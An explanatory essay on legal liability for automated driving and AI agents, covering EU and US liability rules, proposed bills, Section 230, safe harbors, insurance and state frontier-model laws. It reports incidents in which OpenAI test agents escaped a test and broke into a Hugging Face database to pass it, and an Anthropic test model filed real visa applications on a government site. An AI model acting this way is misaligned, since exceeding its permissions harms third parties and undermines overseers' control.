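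Suppose a system has one serious crash every ten million miles, each crash does $1 million of harm, and an owner uses the system for 5,000 miles a year. The expected harm is $500 a year. If the human is the driver, and courts on average make the carmaker pay a tenth of the losses, the carmaker expects to pay $50 a year. If the carmaker is responsible for everything that happens while the system is driving, it expects to pay the full $500. A company would have to charge far more for Level 3 or make it far safer, even though it might be selling almost the same machine.

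Tesla's correspondence with California's vehicle regulator suggests how much the label matters. In late 2020 a Tesla lawyer told the Department of Motor Vehicles that the company's new feature for driving on city streets was a Level 2 system. California requires permits for testing Level 3 and above, and permit holders must report collisions. By staying at Level 2, Tesla could let thousands of customers use the feature without those permits. The letters do not show that Tesla would have offered Level 3 under another rule, and the system did make mistakes that a human had to correct.

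Audi presented a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon in 2017, and Germany changed its traffic law that year to let drivers look away from the road while such a system was driving. But no international rule yet allowed regulators to approve such a car for general sale. In 2020 Audi gave up on the feature for that model, citing the lack of a legal framework. Two months later, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards adopted a rule that limited Level 3 systems to 60 kilometres an hour. Mercedes began selling a system with that top speed in Germany in 2022.

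Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that its system caused while driving, which removes the problem of divided blame. The UN body raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres an hour from 2023, but two years later Mercedes had reached only 95, so by then engineering was limiting the system more than law was. Mercedes also obtained approval in Nevada and California and sold Level 3 cars there for use on certain motorways at up to 40 miles an hour. In January 2026 it dropped the Level 3 option from its revised S-Class, which the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* attributed to weak demand and high costs. Liability may have been among those costs, but Mercedes has published no breakdown. The company kept working on Level 2 systems that can handle city streets.

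A jury has since shown that Level 2 status does not fully protect a carmaker from liability. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. Its share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California in which juries blamed the driver or found no defect.

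The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. General Motors already did this with Super Cruise, which works only on mapped roads and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching. Both companies operated under the same American liability law, so the law alone did not produce the safer design.

Regulators' effect on Tesla is easier to trace. In December 2023 Tesla added stronger warnings to more than two million cars, in a recall that followed a federal investigation. Two years later a California administrative judge found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and the state threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing by February 2026. In January it had also stopped including Autopilot's steering feature with new cars in the United States and Canada. The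 ruling is one explanation for removing the feature, but the removal also steered buyers towards a paid subscription for Tesla's more advanced system.

In 2025, Tesla staffed its taxis differently in Texas and California because of state law, although the cars were the same model and ran closely related software. A 2017 Texas law lets cars operate without a human driver and treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. It started a similar service around San Francisco weeks later, but it lacked the permits California requires for driverless cars, so an employee sat behind the wheel.

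## How the liability rules and safe harbors proposed for AI would work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test and, to pass it, broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). It is less clear whether a court would make OpenAI pay. The liability rules described so far were not written with such agents in mind, and legislators on both sides of the Atlantic are now arguing about rules written for them.

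### Strict liability in Europe

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The manufacturer must pay for the harm a defect causes even if it was careful, and no contract with the victim can remove that liability.

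The victim still has to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the victim's account is likely to be right.

The steamboat act of 1838 similarly presumed that the owner of an exploded boiler had been negligent. It achieved little, partly because most owners had few assets. Large AI developers have far more, so European victims should have a better chance of collecting damages. But steamboat engineers also did not know why boilers burst, and AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaved. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.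 Member states may remove this defence, so the same failure could lead to damages in one country and none in another.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are among the most likely results of an agent's mistake. On 13 October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive either, because it is a company and because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and not on the market.

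Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The older national rules, which never settled whether software is a product, apply until parliament acts, although judges must read them in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive, which it withdrew in 2025. Without imposing strict liability, it would have helped people suing over a company's carelessness by letting courts presume that the carelessness had led to what the AI system did. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation, which the centre-right opposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports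 that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The product directive already covers such failures in AI systems. Her stronger point was that a new law should cover testing and development, where the Hugging Face break-in happened.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member of the European Parliament, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Fines may make developers more careful, but they do not compensate the people an AI system harms.

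### Bills in the US Congress

In the United States, the administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that few precedents define how careful an AI developer has to be. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents might do things a person could be prosecuted for, with nobody responsible under existing law. His article *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law.

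Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that judges could adapt old principles of accident law to AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The main proposals differ in what a victim would have to show.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the victim would have to show |
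|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, 2025) | Mainly the developer | A lack of reasonable care, or a defective design |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | The developer or the agent's operator | For developers, a lack of reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills |
| CLAIM Act (draft by Representative Lori Trahan, October 2026) | The developer | Harm from the AI system, even if the developer took reasonable care |
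| Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability (July 2026) | Every frontier developer in the chain | Catastrophic harm that the model caused |

The Hawley–Murphy bill is closest to ordinary negligence but also includes criminal liability for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) reports that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft resembles the strict product liability that American courts applied to aircraft makers from the 1960s, but aircraft makers could usually learn from the wreckage what had failed.

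The imaginary space heater would have the same design under negligence or strict liability, because a court could see that the maker had left out a $60 switch. AI developers, by contrast, are still working out what a careful company should do. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $30 million in lost sales and prevent $50 million of expected damage. If no rival tests for that long, a jury may decide that a careful company would not have done so either. The developer then has no legal reason to run the tests under negligence, whereas under strict liability it would give up the $30 million in sales to avoid paying for the $50 million of expected damage.

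The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a design defect from an unexplained failure, without proof of a specific defect, if the failure was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would also allow claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design without defining the phrase. The bill's text (US Congress) treats the choice of training data as part of the design, so a victim could challenge how a company made its model as well as the filters around it.

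According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A retroactive rule can change who pays for an accident, but not the design of a system already released.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of bill. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were also debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for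 proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

The closest precedent is the FDA's full review of high-risk medical devices, which preempts many state-law claims. The Senate bill's effect would therefore depend on whether it preempted only state AI statutes or also the ordinary injury law that families are using to sue OpenAI. The FDA comparison is weak in one respect, because an approved pacemaker stays the same until its maker asks to change it, whereas developers update their models often and customers connect them to new tools.

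Another draft, by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would impose a duty of care on developers and the companies that deploy their systems. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks the draft could leave considerable room for state law, despite its stated aim of a single federal rulebook.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

A company has no immunity under Section 230 for material it helped to create, and a chatbot generates its own text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI composes would fall outside it.

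The immunity is more plausible when a chatbot copies a sentence from a website word for word, because the website's author provided the information. A summary falls between copying and writing new text. Developers could also argue that the user who typed the request, or who invented a character on Character.AI, was partly responsible for the reply. That argument has an obvious weakness, because immunity under the section depends on whether the company helped create the text, regardless of who else did.

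In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech rather than claiming immunity under Section 230. OpenAI defeated an early defamation claim without that immunity. Radio host Mark Walters had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Prodigy had similarly won its 1999 case under ordinary defamation law.

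Immunity would leave victims of a chatbot worse off than victims of a website. Someone defamed by a website's user can at least try to find that user, but if a chatbot generates a false accusation, there may be nobody to sue except the developer. The developer also has more control than a website does, because it can train its model not to accuse private people of crimes. Liability could therefore change the design of chatbots in a way it could not change a bulletin board.

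### Protection for developers

Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". That overstated what the public record shows. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, notes that an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver would most likely protect the companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and would not stop someone harmed by AI from suing.

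OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that was closer to an exemption. Under the bill, a developer that published safety reports would not be liable for mass casualties or billion-dollar losses unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would have been a safe harbor, but its condition was easy to meet. The copyright safe harbor requires a host to remove a particular file, and a court can check whether it did. A developer could meet the Illinois condition by publishing a report without reducing the danger it described.

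Other proposals attach conditions that may do more. In a 2025 report on harm from AI agents, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers published the tools' specifications and known failures. This resembles the rule that a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But while a doctor can often judge whether a drug suits a patient, they may find it much harder to tell when a chatbot's fluent diagnosis is wrong.

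The administration has also offered relief to companies that report incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice copy failed to load. A White House task force then told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 9 October the task force threatened unspecified consequences for delay. In November it changed course and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, because the old policy might discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

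Suppose an incident has done $10 million of harm and the company has a 10% chance of being found out if it keeps quiet. Silence has an expected cost of $1 million, while reporting costs $10 million if the victims then sue successfully. Relief from regulators doesn't change that comparison, because the victims can still sue. The company would prefer to report only if the fine for concealment exceeded $90 million, since a 10% chance of paying that fine plus the $10 million in damages would then cost more than reporting.

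American aviation has a better-tested version of the idea. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA have generally avoided penalties. NASA does not regulate pilots, and it removes their names from the reports. Pilots can report near misses, which injure nobody, so they rarely have to fear private claims. Many AI incidents are also near misses, but so few companies build the most capable models that removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity.

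Secrecy can also keep safety information from people who need it. Medical device makers could report problems to the FDA's unpublished database without attracting lawsuits, but doctors could not consult those reports when choosing a device. Another approach would protect only the information companies share with each other. A House draft would extend a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call (2026).

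### Harm too large for a company to pay

Strict liability gives a company no extra reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. It would spend up to $100 million a year to halve the risk, although halving it would be worth $500 million a year to society.

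In a 2024 article, Weil proposed using smaller accidents to collect the damages a developer could not pay after a disaster. Suppose smaller accidents with the same cause happen about once every ten years, 100 times as often as the disaster. The developer would otherwise avoid paying for $800 million of expected harm a year, so a court would add ten years' worth, $8 billion, in punitive damages to each smaller accident. The developer could afford that and would have the full incentive to reduce the risk.

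The $8 billion award assumes that lesser accidents are 100 times as common as disasters, and that ratio is hard to estimate. If they are 1,000 times as common, the right award is $800 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be acceptable. An $8 billion award for an accident that did $10 million of harm would be 800 times the compensation.

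Other proposals follow the nuclear model. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that frontier developers alone should be liable for catastrophic accidents, that their liability should be strict but limited, and that the law should require them to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation. His second 2024 paper proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies will not. The 1957 nuclear scheme based its fee only on a reactor's size, but Trout's would set each developer's fee by surveying experts about the risk. In the example above, the fee would be $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $500 million. If the experts misjudged the risk by a factor of ten, the fee would be wrong by the same factor.

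A pool on the Price-Anderson model would spread losses less widely with so few members. If five developers equally shared the cost of a $100 billion disaster after the first $500 million, which insurance would cover, each would owe $19.9 billion. The developer responsible would cover about 20% of the loss, including its insurance, compared with 6% for the operator in the nuclear example. The other four would have a strong reason to watch it, which could help safety. But they would also be its rivals, and inspecting a competitor's unreleased model might raise trade secret and antitrust issues.

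The argument for a liability cap is also weaker than it was in 1957, when companies hesitated to enter a nuclear power industry that barely existed. Developers are already building frontier AI models without a cap. Congress could still decide that a cap was a fair trade for compulsory insurance, which would at least guarantee victims some money. Without that insurance, a cap would mainly shift losses onto victims.

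Insurers have been withdrawing from some of this risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from the same AI provider's mistake. A flaw in a popular model affects all its users, so the resulting losses are not independent in the way that house fires mostly are.

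Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI policies, so some AI risks can be insured. A business whose policy excludes AI may be more cautious about deploying an agent, as Rosenthal would expect from her reading of the nuclear insurers' reluctance. But if a small firm deploys one anyway, it may have neither the insurance nor the assets to compensate its victims.

### State laws on frontier models

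California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure over liability. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois law takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A draft House bill would apply such requirements nationwide and impose civil penalties on developers that broke them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The bill would also override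 some state AI laws for three years.

The new state AI laws are closer to the vague steamboat inspections of 1838 than to the numerical limits of 1852, because each developer writes its own safety plan. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the inspectors of 1838. Regulators cannot yet copy the 1852 act, because there is no accepted measure of a model's danger comparable to pounds per square inch for boiler pressure.

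New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. In the earlier example, a fine of that size raises the expected cost of silence from $1 million to $1.1 million, still far below the $10 million cost of reporting. Whistleblowers may matter more than the fine. If they raised the chance of discovery to 95%, the expected cost of silence would be $10.45 million, and the company would do better to report.

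A victim's lawyer could also cite a broken promise in a safety plan as evidence of carelessness, even though the state laws do not create a general right for victims to sue. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The programmers who followed von Lohmann's advice on file sharing had the same kind of incentive to avoid creating evidence.

### Tracing the cause and finding a defendant

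Several parties may contribute to an accident involving an AI agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts a simpler case, in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a bereavement refund that the airline did not offer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot's developer was also at fault.

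The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes joint and several liability for catastrophic harm, which would let a victim collect the whole sum from any frontier developer in the chain. The developers would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution. Its companion bill on product liability would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. These rules protect victims when a defendant is bankrupt, but they make the richest company in the chain responsible for customers it may know little about. Chemical companies in that position stopped selling materials for implants. An AI developer might similarly refuse to serve hospitals or power companies, even those that could use its model safely.

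The Fulcrum describes a White House-friendly federal framework that would do the reverse. Developers would not be responsible for misuse by third parties, and Congress would avoid creating open-ended liability. That rule would protect a developer whose customer used a model to commit fraud. It would barely address the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were not following a third party's criminal plan.

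Some harms are hard to trace to an AI system, much as nobody could show which car had worsened a person's asthma. A rejected job applicant, for instance, may not know that the employer used a model to assess the application. Records would help, and at the September hearing Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning text they generate before acting. But liability gives companies a reason to delete such records unless the law also punishes deletion, for example by presuming a defect when evidence is missing.

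Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, raise the same control problem as file-sharing networks. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model or see what people do with it, and a user can remove its safeguards. If liability depended on control, developers could avoid it by releasing the weights. If a developer remained liable for every copy, its expected legal costs could easily exceed its income from a model it gives away, and it might stop releasing weights. The European directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product.

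The same problem arises with foreign developers. The AI LEAD Act would ban them from deploying their systems unless they appointed an American agent to receive lawsuits. Under the European directive, a victim can claim against the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Both rules are effective when a company wants to sell in the market, as American emission limits were with Volvo. Neither helps much when an anonymous user downloads a Chinese model, because there may be no importer to sue and an American judgment is unlikely to be enforceable in China.

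Courts are also slow. A federal jury decided in 2025 who was to blame for a 2019 Tesla crash, and by then Tesla had changed its driver-assistance software many times. A verdict on an old model may give engineers little guidance about a new one. The delay matters less if companies respond when they are sued, as OpenAI and Character.AI seem to have done. The European directive also makes a manufacturer liable for defects introduced by its later updates, so a company cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

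### The costs and benefits of more liability

Opponents of these bills make several arguments. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the wider economy. Republican senators at the September hearing stressed competition with China. Strict rules may also protect the large developers they are meant to discipline, because start-ups cannot spread the cost of lawyers and insurance over millions of customers. Lawsuits can delay improvements, as they did for medical devices. An AI agent that occasionally makes expensive mistakes may still make fewer than the people it replaces, in which case a rule that kept it off the market would make people less safe.

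The competition argument is weaker for rules that apply to everyone who sells in the same market. A Chinese company offering an agent to American hospitals would face the same liability as OpenAI, if courts could reach it. American developers would be at a disadvantage mainly in other countries, or if liability slowed the research they use everywhere.

Developers know more about their models than legislators do, so supporters of liability want to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. This would give developers a reason to use their knowledge, and Congress would not have to choose a safety technique that might soon be obsolete. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable agent, but liability would also protect people who had no such choice, such as a hospital patient whose records an agent destroys. Strict liability also makes developers consider how widely to deploy a system,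 which courts judging negligence seldom examine. If a perfectly careful developer's agent still causes $1 of harm per task, only strict liability gives the developer a reason to limit its use on tasks worth less than $1.

The two sides disagree partly about how much of AI's benefit developers receive. Suppose a model produces $100 million of benefits, of which its developer receives $20 million, and does $30 million of harm to bystanders. Society gains $70 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million, so it would release the model only if it were immune. If the harm were $150 million, society would lose $50 million. Strict liability would prevent that release, but an immune developer would still release the model because it would receive $20 million.

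The vaccine fund offers a way to avoid part of this dilemma. Congress taxed each dose to pay injured people, so companies could keep making vaccines whose benefits far exceeded their price. A tax on AI use could likewise pay people harmed by AI agents, even when nobody could identify a defect. But a uniform tax would charge careful developers as much as careless ones, and regulators cannot yet measure the difference well enough to set separate rates.
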